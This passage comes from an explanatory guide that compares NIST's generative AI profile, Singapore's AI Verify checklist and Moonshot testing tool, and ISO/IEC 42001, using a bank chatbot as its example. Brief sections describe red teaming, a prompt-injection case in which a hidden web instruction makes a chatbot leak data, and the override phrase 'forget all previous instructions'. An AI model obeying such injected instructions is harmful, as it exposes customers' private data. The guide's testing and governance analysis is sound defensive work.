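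The advice on suppliers is more specific. The two subcategories on third parties have 17 of the 58 Govern actions, and several could go almost directly into a contract. NIST suggests a clause that lets the customer evaluate the supplier's processes (GV-6.1-006), and others that assign liability for incidents, require notice of serious ones and set response times (GV-6.2-007). It also suggests planning a fallback, which may mean staff doing the work by hand (GV-6.2-006). Singapore's framework left the division of responsibility between companies to later work led by developers, so a bank that has to sign a contract soon will get more from NIST here. However, a large AI company may not accept such clauses from a medium-sized bank.

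NIST admits that current methods for testing models before release "may be inadequate". Passing a professional licensing exam doesn't show that a model can do the professional's job, because the exam was designed for people. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use either, since small changes to a prompt can change the answer and people use these systems in many different ways.

NIST supplements benchmarks with what it calls structured public feedback, which includes focus groups and surveys, field tests in conditions close to real use, and red teaming. For example, a bank might watch 30 recent borrowers use its chatbot, then check whether they understood what it told them about their loans. NIST also suggests keeping the people who run such exercises separate from those who developed the system (MS-1.3-003), which may be hard for a small firm.

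Content provenance is the history of a piece of content, including who or what made it, when, and how it has changed since. Companies can record this in data attached to the file or in a watermark, which is a signal embedded in the content. Provenance features heavily in the profile. About a third of the actions (73 of 212) are tagged "Information Integrity", compared with 18 tagged "Confabulation", and many of those 73 concern provenance.

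Some of the provenance actions are in odd places. Measure 2.2 covers protecting the people who take part in evaluations and making sure they represent the relevant population, yet its first action is about statistical bias in content provenance. The most likely explanation is that the working group had a lot to contribute on provenance and NIST had to fit it under headings written earlier for other purposes. Much of the provenance advice matters little for a text chatbot that answers questions about loans, but it would matter more if the bank's marketing department began generating images.

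Incident disclosure covers events in which an AI system contributes, directly or indirectly, to harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. NIST wrote in the profile that there were then no formal channels for reporting such incidents. Public databases collected them, but each had its own criteria for inclusion, and some used the amount of media coverage. NIST suggested that companies at least define what their own incident reports must contain, such as the system, the date, a description, the impact and who was affected (GV-4.3-002).

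More than two years later, NIST was still working on the wider problem of incident management. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, summarises a meeting in May with more than 400 participants. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's name since September 2026 for AI of any capability.) The bulletin lists future work that includes updating NIST's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The bank can start its own incident log without waiting for this work, but it will have to agree with its suppliers on who notifies whom about incidents.

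### Strengths and weaknesses of an overlay

Companies that already use the framework can add fields to an inventory or questions to a supplier review, which is much less work than setting up a parallel system that soon stops matching the first. The fixed item numbers also help outsiders. Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* links NIST's items to a catalogue of security and privacy measures that companies may already have in place. It lists Govern 1.1 and GV-1.1-001 separately but links both to the same compliance measure. A company with that measure may only need to check that it covers generative AI.

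NIST also used this method in a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity, which organises its guidance by the functions, categories and subcategories of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. That suits security teams, which probably already know those headings, but a company using both profiles will have to keep track of two sets.

The main weakness is that NIST does not rank the actions. Being able to switch a system off (GV-1.7-001) has the same standing as using charts to explain a model's behaviour to non-specialists (MG-4.2-003). A large bank can assign the 212 actions to several departments, but a firm with two people for the job has to choose among them, and choosing well takes knowledge it may not have. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that the actions may require experience in governance, system design and testing.

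NIST had good reason not to rank all 212 actions, because it wrote for every sector and a ranking that suited a lender would not suit a hospital or a games studio. In the general framework, NIST also tells users to begin measuring with their most significant risks, which they can identify better than NIST can. It had less reason not to mark a small core of actions that nearly everyone needs, such as keeping an inventory, having an off switch and setting a procedure for incidents.

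Like the general framework, the profile doesn't set scores that a system must reach. Under GV-1.3-002, a company sets its own minimum performance thresholds and reviews them when deciding whether to release a system. A reviewer who thinks a threshold is reckless can't cite a number in the profile against it, but can check whether the company wrote the threshold down before testing and whether anyone with the power to delay the launch saw the result.

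Because the actions are numbered, a company can list each one, mark it as adopted, not applicable or declined, and name the document that proves it. It should do the same for the subcategories of the general framework, including the 23 that the profile does not address.

The profile is also becoming outdated. NIST limited it to risks for which it had evidence in 2024, set aside speculative risks from more advanced systems, and said that future updates might add more. The 212 actions mention autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, once, in a long list of security threats. If the bank let its chatbot change customers' repayment dates instead of just explaining them, it would find little about that in the profile and would have to rely on the general framework's advice about human oversight.

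### What is happening to the framework underneath

According to NIST, the White House's July 2025 instruction to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion was about the general framework. But the profile repeats the framework's wording and depends on its numbering, so changes to the framework can leave the profile out of date.

The third category of Govern shows how this could happen. Its heading in the 2023 text is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The profile lists five actions under that heading, at Govern 3.2, covering independent evaluations, testing roles, the questions a system should refuse, user feedback, and anticipating threats. None is about hiring. If NIST deletes or renumbers the category, these actions will need a new place.

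The wording of Map 1.2 in the general framework includes "demographic diversity", and the first action under it in the generative AI profile recommends teams drawn from a wide range of demographic groups. If NIST changed this language, it would have to edit both documents to keep them consistent.

Misinformation is a bigger subject in the profile because it falls under information integrity, the risk with 73 tagged actions. Most of these actions would still make sense without the word "misinformation". Tracing a video's origin, for example, is useful against fraud. Only four actions have the "Environmental" tag, and they deal mainly with energy, water and carbon, so whether an instruction about "climate change" covers them is open to interpretation. Editing a voluntary framework doesn't change the law on discrimination in lending, so the bank still has reason to compare how its systems treat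 different groups.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment. Its one-sentence summary described the draft as the successor to version 1.0 and did not mention the generative AI profile. The illustration with the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which suggests that the top-level structure will remain.

The levels below that matter more to anyone using the profile. For example, if the inventory moved from Govern 1.6 to Govern 1.5, GV-1.6-003 would point to the wrong subject. NIST could publish a matching profile, absorb the generative actions into version 2.0, or leave the 2024 profile attached to version 1.0. Companies that rely on the profile have good reason to compare the draft's subcategories with the old ones and comment while they can.

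Until NIST finishes the new version, the bank can protect its records with little effort. Its policy should name the versions it follows, "AI RMF 1.0 and AI 600-1 (July 2024)", and its files should include the wording of each subcategory next to its number. Then, if the numbering changes, whoever updates the files will know what the old numbers meant.

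## Adapting an existing assurance checklist to generative AI

The bank has completed the AI Verify checklist for its credit model, with a document supporting each "Yes" answer. It wants to reuse as much of this work as it can for the chatbot. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation revised the checklist in May 2025 for companies in this position. They kept the 11 principles and labelled every item as applying to traditional AI, generative AI or both.

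### How an item works

Every item in the AI Verify Testing Framework links a principle to an outcome, a process and a piece of evidence. Item 1.5.1, for example, falls under the principle of Transparency (1). The outcome (1.5) is that users are told whenever an incident has occurred, the process (1.5.1) is having a way to tell them, and the evidence is a communication plan. The company can add an explanation to each answer. Technical tests use measured values as evidence instead of documents.

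In this example, the evidence does not prove that the outcome was achieved. A bank that wrote a good communication plan but told nobody about a later data leak could still answer "Yes" to 1.5.1.

### How many items carry over

The revised framework has 107 process checks and five technical tests, for a total of 112 numbered items. The table shows how many of the 112 have each label.

| Principle | Both | Traditional only | Generative only | Total |
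|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 12 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Explainability | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reproducibility | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Safety | 11 | 0 | 6 | 17 |
| Security | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Robustness | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Fairness | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Data governance | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Accountability | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
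| Total | 94 | 8 | 10 | 112 |

For the chatbot, the bank can skip the eight items specific to traditional AI but must answer the other 104. The items on security, accountability, human oversight and inclusive growth apply to both kinds of AI. Most of the items specific to generative AI are under safety and cover harmful content, fine-tuning, fact-checking and the origin of content. The fairness guidance carries over least well because much of it relied on comparing error rates between groups.

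Much of the old wording also survived. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), the sample report on a mock credit model, prints all 85 earlier process checks. IMDA and the Foundation rewrote the 14 on security. Of the other 71, 68 have a recognisable successor in the new version, and 62 of those now apply to both kinds of AI. Two of the three missing checks were duplicates.

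But many of the surviving checks changed in substance. The old check on repeatability required evidence that a model "produces the same output based on the same input", and gave a statistical formula for the acceptable difference. The new one (3.6.1) accepts "consistent/similar output" within limits that the system's owner sets. A chatbot could pass even if it words its answer differently each time, as long as it always quotes the right fee. The bank can reuse the check's heading for the chatbot, but not the evidence it gathered for the credit model.

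The labels also don't distinguish between companies that build models and companies that rent them. Several reproducibility items labelled "both" involve keeping versions of the training code, training data and rejected models. The bank has none of these for its chatbot. It can answer "N/A" with a reason and focus on items 3.12.1 (checking a supplier's accuracy claims with the bank's own test set) and 9.9.2 (finding out how the supplier built and tested the model).

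Anyone comparing two companies' totals should check which version each company used. The AI Verify Foundation's web page for the framework shows 106 checks, divided differently among the principles, while its documentation for version 2.0 of the original software still refers to 85.

### Four items and their labels

Item 2.1.1, on feature contributions, is the old explainability test, which ranks the inputs behind a model's predictions. It is labelled as applying only to traditional AI, which is reasonable because a typed question has no fixed fields to rank. For generative AI, item 2.2.1 suggests counterfactual prompts, which change one detail of a question to see how the answer changes. This can reveal what influences a chatbot, but it is a suggestion within a process check, and the checklist has no technical test of explainability for generative AI.

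Item 3.10.1 also applies only to traditional AI. It covers recording the statistical distribution of a model's inputs and outputs, so that the company notices any shift when it retrains the model. One suggested measure of the shift, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. If 20% of applicants in last year's training data earned under $3,000 a month, 35% of those in this year's data do, and the gap is widest at that income, the statistic is 0.15.

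The other suggested measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each income band, the bank multiplies the new share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old share, then adds up the results. With just two bands, above and below $3,000, this gives 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.20) + 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.80), or about 0.06. Identical distributions would give zero. The framework doesn't set a value at which the bank should investigate.

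Item 3.10.1 presumably has its label because free text has no columns to compare and most deployers don't retrain the language model. But a chatbot's inputs and outputs can shift too. If the developer replaces the model and the chatbot then refuses 12% of questions instead of 3%, the bank should want to know. Two items labelled "both", 6.2.1 and 6.7.1, already include monitoring for this kind of drift, so the bank has good reason to ignore the label on 3.10.1 and track a few simple figures such as the refusal rate.

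Item 1.1.3 applies only to generative AI and requires labels or disclaimers so that users know when they are dealing with AI and understand where its content came from. The evidence should show that users understand that the content may contain errors and that there is no human behind it with whom they might form a relationship. The suggested methods include interviews, questionnaires after a trial, and observing how people use the system. Asking 30 trial users who or what they thought had written the replies would therefore provide better evidence than a screenshot of the words "AI assistant". The credit model doesn't need this item because item 1.1.2 already covers telling applicants that AI is involved, and item 1.1.4 covers telling them which factors led to the decision.

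Item 3.4.1, on logging, applies to both the credit model and the chatbot. The company records all of a model's inputs and outputs and keeps them for a "reasonable duration" so that people can review them. For the credit model, an entry might be one row with the applicant's details, the prediction, and whether the loan officer accepted it. For the chatbot, it would be a conversation.

The label is right, but the examples of what to log still fit the credit model better. They are the system's decisions or recommendations and whether a person accepted them. To find out why the chatbot quoted the wrong fee, the bank would also need a record of the passages retrieved from the loan guide. This is covered by a generative item, 6.7.2, which includes logging prompts and linking answers to their sources. Conversation logs also contain more personal information than the bank may expect, so it must consider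 data protection law when setting the retention period.

### Labels to question

Item 3.3.1 is labelled "traditional", although it only involves recording which model and source code produced each output. The bank can do this for a chatbot by saving a version name with every reply, and item 9.8.1, labelled "both", requires much the same thing. A note beside 3.3.1 describes mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as "still nascent". This may explain the "traditional" label, since nobody can fully trace a chatbot's sentence through the model's internal calculations.

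Several of the fairness labels are also doubtful. Item 7.7.1 covers consulting affected communities, such as older people or people with disabilities, about what fairness should mean. This is at least as useful for a chatbot as for a credit model, and 9.10.1, which applies to both, begins "In addition to 7.7.1". Item 7.5.1 covers choosing a fairness metric. The metrics it lists are for predictions, so its label is understandable. But 7.4.1 and 7.9.1 require companies to monitor fairness metrics for generative AI as well, which they can't do without first choosing them.

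Item 7.3.1 covers counterfactual fairness, which holds when changing only a personal characteristic doesn't change the decision. Testers also check chatbots for this by sending the same question from "Mr Tan" and "Mrs Tan", and NIST recommends a version of this test in its generative AI profile.

Some of the items labelled "both" have the opposite problem. Item 10.3.3 covers detecting inputs that are unusual compared with the training data, which the bank can hardly do without access to that data. Item 7.11.1 suggests balancing a training set by using SMOTE, a technique designed for numerical data, to create artificial records for small groups. A developer might find an equivalent for text, but the bank can't rebalance the training data of a model it rents.

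The labels are a good first filter, but the bank shouldn't leave out an item just because of its label. It can check whether the concern behind each of the eight traditional items applies to the chatbot. The concern applies for at least five of them: 3.3.1, 3.10.1, 7.3.1, 7.5.1 and 7.7.1.

### Two test programs

The technical tests changed much more than the process checks. Of the original three, the test of feature contributions and the comparison of error rates now apply only to traditional AI. The third, on robustness, is labelled "both" but uses a different method for each. For the credit model, the tester still compares accuracy on original and altered data. For the chatbot, the tester adds typos, synonyms or odd punctuation to a set of prompts and scores the answers in the same way as before. The other two technical tests, on safety (4.1.1) and harm to individuals or groups (7.2.1),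 are new and apply only to generative AI. Both combine red teaming with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs with a scoring rule.

The original software couldn't run any of this, so in 2024 the AI Verify Foundation released a second program, Project Moonshot. The comparison below uses the foundation's *Standalone model vs Model pipeline* for the original software and its *Moonshot*, which describes an early version, for the new one.

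| | Original AI Verify software | Project Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Models that classify or predict a number | Language models and applications built on them |
| Access to the model | Loads a file, or connects over a network for tabular data | Connects over a network |
| Test material | Past records with known outcomes, or images | Prompts, with a correct answer where there is one |
| Scoring | Error rates by group, feature contributions, change in accuracy | A metric chosen for each test, such as a program that detects toxic language |
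| Report | Charts and values, with a summary of the process checks | Scores, optional grades from A to E, charts, and a log of every prompt and reply |

Moonshot calls each benchmark test a "recipe" and a set of them a "cookbook". One recipe gives the system a toxic phrase to complete and measures how toxic the result is. Scores from 0 to 19 earn an A, and scores from 80 to 100 earn an E. The score is probably the percentage of toxic replies, so a chatbot that gave 19 toxic replies in 100 would still get an A. A bank would not accept that rate, so the bank should report the score as well as the grade, and someone should read the worst replies in the log.

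In another example, from the AI Verify Foundation's documentation, a test prompts the system for information it shouldn't disclose. The score is the share of prompts it refuses, so a higher score is better. But a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score, so the bank also needs to test whether its chatbot answers ordinary questions.

For red teaming, Moonshot lets people send hostile prompts to several systems at once and compare the replies. Its attack modules generate such prompts automatically.

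The bank also has to decide what to connect Moonshot to. Moonshot has ready-made connectors that need only an access key for models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Using one of these would test the rented model without the bank's instructions, filters or loan documents. To test the chatbot its customers use, the bank has to write its own connector, which the AI Verify Foundation says takes little code.

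IMDA describes a later, general release that can run tests automatically whenever the company updates its application. The first tests were for question-and-answer applications, which suits the bank. They cover hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, the final version of Singapore's Starter Kit for testing such applications also covers bias in decision-making. The bank should check whether its copy of Moonshot tests for bias before using the results as evidence for 7.2.1. A separate web application handles the process checks for generative AI and produces a summary report, so the bank may have to use two programs for its chatbot and a third for its credit model.

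### Crosswalks and ISO/IEC 42001

A bank that operates in several countries may have to show that it follows more than one framework. One of these may be ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023 (Sigman, 2025, *ISO 42001*). The standard covers an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. Its Annex A lists 38 controls, on subjects from data quality to suppliers. Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, unlike AI Verify, but the certificate covers how the organisation manages AI and does not guarantee that a particular chatbot works well.

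Crosswalks between these frameworks are meant to save companies from doing the same work twice. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the first crosswalk as a guide to using one framework to meet another's criteria. The AI Verify Foundation says companies can use its toolkit to demonstrate alignment with ISO/IEC 42001 "without onerous cost".

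The crosswalks vary a lot in precision. The first, NIST (2023), matches AI Verify to whole categories of the general framework. It places the old check on logging, along with every other reproducibility check, under Map 2, which is about categorising an AI system. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which covers ISO/IEC 42001, matches groups of controls to groups of checks. The latest, NIST (2025), is much more precise because it goes through the generative AI profile action by action. IMDA supplied this latest crosswalk, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*.

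The two older crosswalks also use AI Verify's old numbering. Logging used to be 3.6.1 and is now 3.4.1, while the new 3.6.1 covers repeatability. The ISO crosswalk refers to a section 12, which no longer exists. To use either crosswalk with the current checklist, the bank has to look up the old wording and then find where it appears now.

The 2025 crosswalk matches each of the profile's 212 actions to at least one AI Verify item, but only 58 of AI Verify's 112 items appear in it. Those 58 include all ten generative items but none of the reproducibility items. A company that finished its NIST work first and relied on the crosswalk would have nothing to file under reproducibility.

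Matched items can also differ in what they require. Item 9.10.1, on getting feedback from people outside the development team, is matched to 19 NIST actions. One of them, MS-1.3-003, is about keeping the people who run feedback exercises separate from the system's developers. Item 9.10.1 covers this separation in one clause near the end, qualified by "where applicable". The bank could truthfully answer "Yes" to 9.10.1 without having done anything about MS-1.3-003.

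The crosswalk also matches four actions for generative AI to 7.6.1 or 7.7.1, which AI Verify labels as applying only to traditional AI. This is another reason to doubt those labels. HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, warns that matched requirements in its own crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 "may not fully cover" what the standard requires.

### One inventory, three frameworks

The inventory of AI systems is a good item to follow through all three frameworks because much of the work overlaps. The bank already has an entry for its chatbot, based on the NIST profile.

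| Framework | Item | What it covers | What the bank's entry still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Govern 1.6 and GV-1.6-003 | A list of AI systems, with details of each generative one | Nothing |
| AI Verify | 9.12.1 | The list, the resources for managing it, risk priorities, exemptions and outside suppliers | A risk rating, resources and a list of suppliers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A.4.2 to A.4.6 | Documentation of the data, tools, computing and people that AI systems use | Tools, computing and staff skills |

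One spreadsheet could cover AI Verify, NIST's framework and the ISO standard with a few more columns. AI Verify's outcome for this item repeats most of NIST's wording for Govern 1.6 and adds the types of resources that ISO lists. NIST's crosswalk to a late draft of the ISO standard matches Govern 1.6 to the ISO guidance on resources.

The table also shows where the match is weaker. The ISO controls in this group are about resources, so a company could document the servers, data and staff behind its two best-known systems and still have no complete list of its AI systems. AI Verify has a similar gap in item 9.12.1, where the process includes an inventory but the evidence is only for "considerations of resources" and risk priorities. A memo on staffing would match that description, so a reviewer should ask for the inventory itself.

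The match is worse for switching a system off. Govern 1.7 covers retiring AI systems safely, and AI Verify's 9.4.1 requires a manual for deactivating a model and a plan for telling the people affected. But NIST's crosswalk to the draft ISO standard matches Govern 1.7 to operation and monitoring. Records showing that the bank monitors its chatbot daily wouldn't prove that anyone knows how to shut it down, what to do with the stored conversations, or who would answer customers' questions afterward.

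Logging is an example of what can happen when an item has no match. The 2025 crosswalk leaves out 3.4.1. The closest item it includes is 5.10.1, a security check on monitoring and logging inputs, while another security check, 5.11.1, covers monitoring outputs. A bank that did only these two checks might keep every hostile prompt and get an alert when its chatbot misbehaved, but delete the ordinary replies. It would then have no record of the chatbot's advice if a customer complained about it three months later.

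### When a completed checklist proves little

The 2023 sample report shows that completing tests can prove very little. It marks three tests as "successfully run" on a mock credit model with an accuracy of 50%, no better than a coin toss. On altered data, the accuracy falls to 26%. The main text calls this drop large, but the annex states, directly below the same two figures, that performance on both datasets is the same.

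The altered data are also odd. In the example shown, the software changed an applicant's age from 86 to 0 and gender code from 1 to about 233,601. A model's mistakes on such records are poor evidence of how it would treat real applicants. The AI Verify Foundation cautions in the report that the method was developed for images and is not well tested on tables. The report is a demonstration with invented data and placeholder explanations, so none of this reflects on a real company, but it shows that the software will produce a professional-looking report whatever the results are.

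The number of "Yes" answers is also a poor guide. Items 6.3.1 and 6.4.1 have different outcomes but the same process and evidence, which is a document, such as a model card, that records the system's intended uses, risks and limits. One document can therefore support two "Yes" answers, and it would also help with 1.2.1 and 4.3.1. Other items combine many measures. Item 4.8.1 includes assessing harmful content, filtering it, documenting the filters, and reviewing outputs regularly. If the bank has done two of these, neither "Yes" nor "No" is accurate, so it should explain which ones it has done.

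The best way to judge a completed checklist is to pick several important items and read the documents that support the answers. The answers below are invented, but someone could easily give each of them in good faith.

| Item | Evidence the bank filed | Why it proves little | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5.1, telling users about incidents | A communication plan | The bank may never have used it | The notice sent after the last incident, or notes from a rehearsal |
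| 3.4.1, logging | A policy requiring logs | The logs may be missing or incomplete | Three conversations, chosen by the reviewer and retrieved from the log |
| 4.1.1, safety tests | The developer's report on its model | It doesn't cover the bank's instructions, filters or documents | Test results for the chatbot itself, with the date, the version and the person who accepted them |
| 9.7.1, suppliers' responsibilities | A signed contract | It may not mention AI | The clauses on model changes, incidents and liability |

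The date of every document is worth comparing with the date of the review, as well as with any changes of model. If all the documents in a folder were written in the week before the review, that suggests the bank produced them for the reviewer.

The labels account for only eight "N/A" answers on a chatbot's checklist. A company that rents its model will have more, but it should give a reason for each. "Our supplier handles this" is a reason only if the company has evidence from the supplier to support it. A "No" can be more useful to a reviewer than a vague "Yes", especially if the bank has written down why, who accepted the risk and when it will look at the item again.

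## Deciding which harms to assess

The AI Verify checklist includes two technical tests for harm caused by generative AI, but the bank first has to decide which harms to test for. Its chatbot could invent a fee, reveal a customer's debts, insult someone, copy a newspaper article or use a lot of electricity. The bank doesn't have the resources to test for everything, and it has no test for some of these harms.

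Published lists are a good place to start. NIST's generative AI profile defines 12 risks and uses them to tag its actions. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a voluntary guide that reached version 1.0 in January 2026, covers only five: data leakage, undesirable content, hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision making, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (messages that try to override a system's protections).

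### The 12 risks in the NIST profile

The definitions below are shortened from NIST's. Most of the examples are invented, but the ones about chief executives and the Pentagon describe real incidents.

| Risk | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A model helps someone with no scientific training plan the production of a toxin |
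| Confabulation | False content that a system presents confidently | The bank's chatbot quotes a fee that doesn't exist |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, stereotypes, and encouragement of self-harm or crime | A chatbot encourages a distressed user to hurt himself |
| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or correct guesses of personal information | A model works out from scattered details that a user is ill |
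| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing resources that models use | A company trains a large model on electricity from coal |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups, or output that is too uniform | An image generator asked for chief executives draws too few women |
| Human-AI configuration | People trusting a system too much or too little, or becoming attached to it | A loan officer approves an AI summary without opening the file |
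| Information integrity | False or misleading content, especially on a large scale | A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly moves the stock market |
| Information security | AI that helps hackers, and attacks on AI systems | A hidden instruction on a web page makes a chatbot send out private data |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, or exposure of trade secrets | A chatbot reproduces pages of a novel |
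| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Abusive imagery, including sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent | Someone makes a fake nude picture of a colleague |
| Value chain and component integration | Parts from other companies that nobody has checked or can trace | A supplier's mislabelled data makes a product fail, and nobody can find the cause |

NIST's 12 risks overlap because it named some after the harm and others after its source. Suppose a supplier's search software gives a chatbot an outdated document, the chatbot invents a fee that the document doesn't list, and a clerk repeats the fee to a customer without checking. That mistake belongs under value chain, confabulation and human-AI configuration. A company that added up its scores for all 12 risks would count it three times.

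Some of the evidence behind the list is also out of date. In 2024, NIST cited research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine could. But in 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A company that copies a likelihood rating from an old document should therefore check what has changed since.

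### Comparing the NIST list with Singapore's

The next table compares NIST's 12 risks with the concerns in Singapore's 2024 framework and the five risks in the Starter Kit. NIST considers each of its risks either new with generative AI or worse because of it, but doesn't say which are which. For hallucination, copyright and bias, the table follows the AI Verify Foundation's split between new and older risks. For the rest, it labels a risk "worse" if people or earlier software already caused the harm.

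| NIST risk | Concern in Singapore's 2024 framework | Starter Kit risk | New or worse? | Can a deployer test for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN information | Dangerous capabilities | Undesirable content | Worse | Partly: refusals are easy to check, but real help to an attacker isn't |
| Confabulation | Hallucination | Hallucination and inaccuracy | New | Yes |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Toxic or harmful output | Undesirable content | Worse | Yes |
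| Data privacy | Personal data in training; leaks of sensitive data | Data leakage | Worse | Leaks, yes; use of data in training, no |
| Environmental impacts | Energy, water and carbon | None | Worse | No |
| Bias or homogenization | Bias | Bias in decision making | Worse | Bias, yes; concentration on a few models, no |
| Human-AI configuration | Treating AI as if it were human | None | Worse | Partly, by observing users |
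| Information integrity | Misinformation, deepfakes, threats to elections | Hallucination and inaccuracy, in part | Worse | Its own output, yes; effects on public information, no |
| Information security | New kinds of attack on models | Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Both: prompt injection is new, hacking is older | Attacks on its own product, yes; crimes committed with other products, no |
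| Intellectual property | Copyright infringement | Data leakage, for trade secrets | New | Copying in output, partly; use of works in training, no |
| Obscene or abusive content | Use of people's images without consent | Undesirable content | Worse | Yes, for its own product |
| Value chain | Unclear responsibility between companies; supply chain security | None | Worse | Mostly no; it needs suppliers' records |

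"New" here means new as a risk of AI. Copyright infringement, for example, is older than computers, but a credit model that outputs only "default" or "no default" can't infringe copyright by reproducing a novel.

NIST's list has no separate entries for some of Singapore's concerns, including the difficulty of explaining a model's output, the difficulty of making models act on human values, and job losses. NIST mentions labour markets only as an example of an effect that goes beyond any single organisation.

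### Harms that no deployer can test for

NIST distinguishes between risks in a model, risks in a particular application, and risks at the "ecosystem level", which arise from the way many organisations use AI. A deployer can test its own application but not the ecosystem.

Public information is one example. The bank can check that its advertising images don't mislead anyone, but it can't measure whether the spread of AI-made pictures is causing people to distrust genuine ones. Its own images would also be only a tiny part of the cause.

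Reliance on a few models is harder to notice because each company's own tests may look fine. NIST warns of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations use the same model for decisions such as lending and therefore fail together. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 2% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given creditworthy applicant is 0.02^5, or about 1 in 300 million. If all five use the same model and it makes the same mistakes at every bank, the chance is 1 in 50. Each bank would measure a 2% error rate in both cases.

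Energy use is hard to measure. NIST cites an estimate that training one language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights across the United States, but it also notes that there is no agreed way to estimate these impacts. A bank that rents a model usually can't see how much electricity its queries use, but it can still reduce the amount. Generating text takes more energy than classifying it, so the bank could sort complaints with a small classifier instead of a large language model.

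The bank should record these harms even though it can't test for them. Under Measure 1.1, NIST expects organisations to document the risks they can't measure, and one of the profile's actions (MS-1.1-009) includes explaining why they can't be measured. A reviewer who reads an entry such as "Energy use: not measured; asked the developer on 3 March, no figures available" can see that the bank considered the matter. The entry is worth keeping even if NIST follows the instruction to remove references to climate change from its general framework.

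### Why the lists differ in length

NIST needed a long list of risks because it wrote for organisations of every kind, including those that train models and those that generate images. Singapore's 2024 framework mentions concerns under each of its nine dimensions, rather than in a numbered list, to explain why governments and companies should act. Many of these concerns are problems for society as a whole.

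IMDA's Starter Kit has a narrower purpose, which is to help companies test text applications shortly before launch. It covers the five risks IMDA considers most common for businesses and supplies test methods for each. Energy use and unclear supply chains would not fit because they don't show up in a chatbot's replies. Over-reliance by users doesn't fit well either, although it can do a lot of damage.

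The kit's fifth risk, vulnerability to adversarial prompts, is a way of causing the other harms. IMDA divides such a prompt into a technique, such as "forget all previous instructions", and a goal, such as obtaining a customer's card number. The bank therefore has to consider leakage both when customers ask ordinary questions and when people try to steal data.

Bengio and colleagues left bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright out of their 2026 report, although the 2025 edition had covered them. They wanted to focus on risks from the most capable systems and to complement other work on AI's broader effects. That is reasonable for a report to governments, but a bank that used the report as its only list of harms would miss bias and data leakage. A list may leave out a serious harm because it falls outside the list's purpose.

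### The selection procedure

Under IMDA's procedure, a company lists the common ways people will use its application, checks which of the five risks apply to each use, and then decides whether each risk is serious enough to be "material".

Starting with the uses helps because one product can carry different risks in different uses. If the bank's chatbot only explains what a fixed-rate loan is, there is little risk of bias in decision making. If it also advises people on whether to apply, biased advice could discourage some groups from applying.

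For the third step, IMDA suggests judging the severity and likelihood of harms. Harms are more severe in fields such as medicine, where a bad answer can injure someone, and when the output affects vulnerable people such as children and older people. The people affected may not be the users, as when a doctor uses a diagnostic tool and its mistakes harm patients. Harms also tend to be more severe if the public can use the application, or if it connects to other systems through which a failure could spread.

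Harm is more likely if the application can act without a person's approval or produces too much output for people to review properly. Complex tasks and free-text questions also make bad output more likely. Fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model further for its own purposes, can also increase the risk because it may weaken the model's existing protections. The developer's test results are useful evidence of how likely harm is, and under Map 5.1 NIST adds experience with similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders.

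IMDA says that organisations generally classify a risk as "material" if bad output could harm their reputation or have legal consequences. It then lists people's safety and life opportunities as "other common considerations". A bank or a hospital should put those considerations first. If a chatbot wrongly discourages a woman from applying for a loan, she goes without it but may never learn of the mistake, so she won't complain and the bank's reputation won't suffer.

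IMDA and NIST also leave each company to define "high", "medium" and "low". The company should write down its definitions before rating anything, or two departments may use the same word for different risks.

### Starting from a list or from the people affected

IMDA recommends two ways to choose a set of risks, sometimes together. In one, which it calls structured down-selection, a company starts with a comprehensive framework, rates every risk in it for each use, and drops the ones that matter least. Applying the NIST list to five uses requires 60 ratings. The work is tedious, but it leaves a record of what the company considered and why it set some risks aside. The method suits hospitals, lenders and anyone else who may have to justify their choices to a regulator.

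In the bottom-up approach, the company begins by asking what matters most to itself and to the people its application affects. This is faster and suits a small firm or an early prototype, especially if mistakes would be easy to fix. But people may overlook harms they have never encountered, and the company may later have to explain why it didn't consider them.

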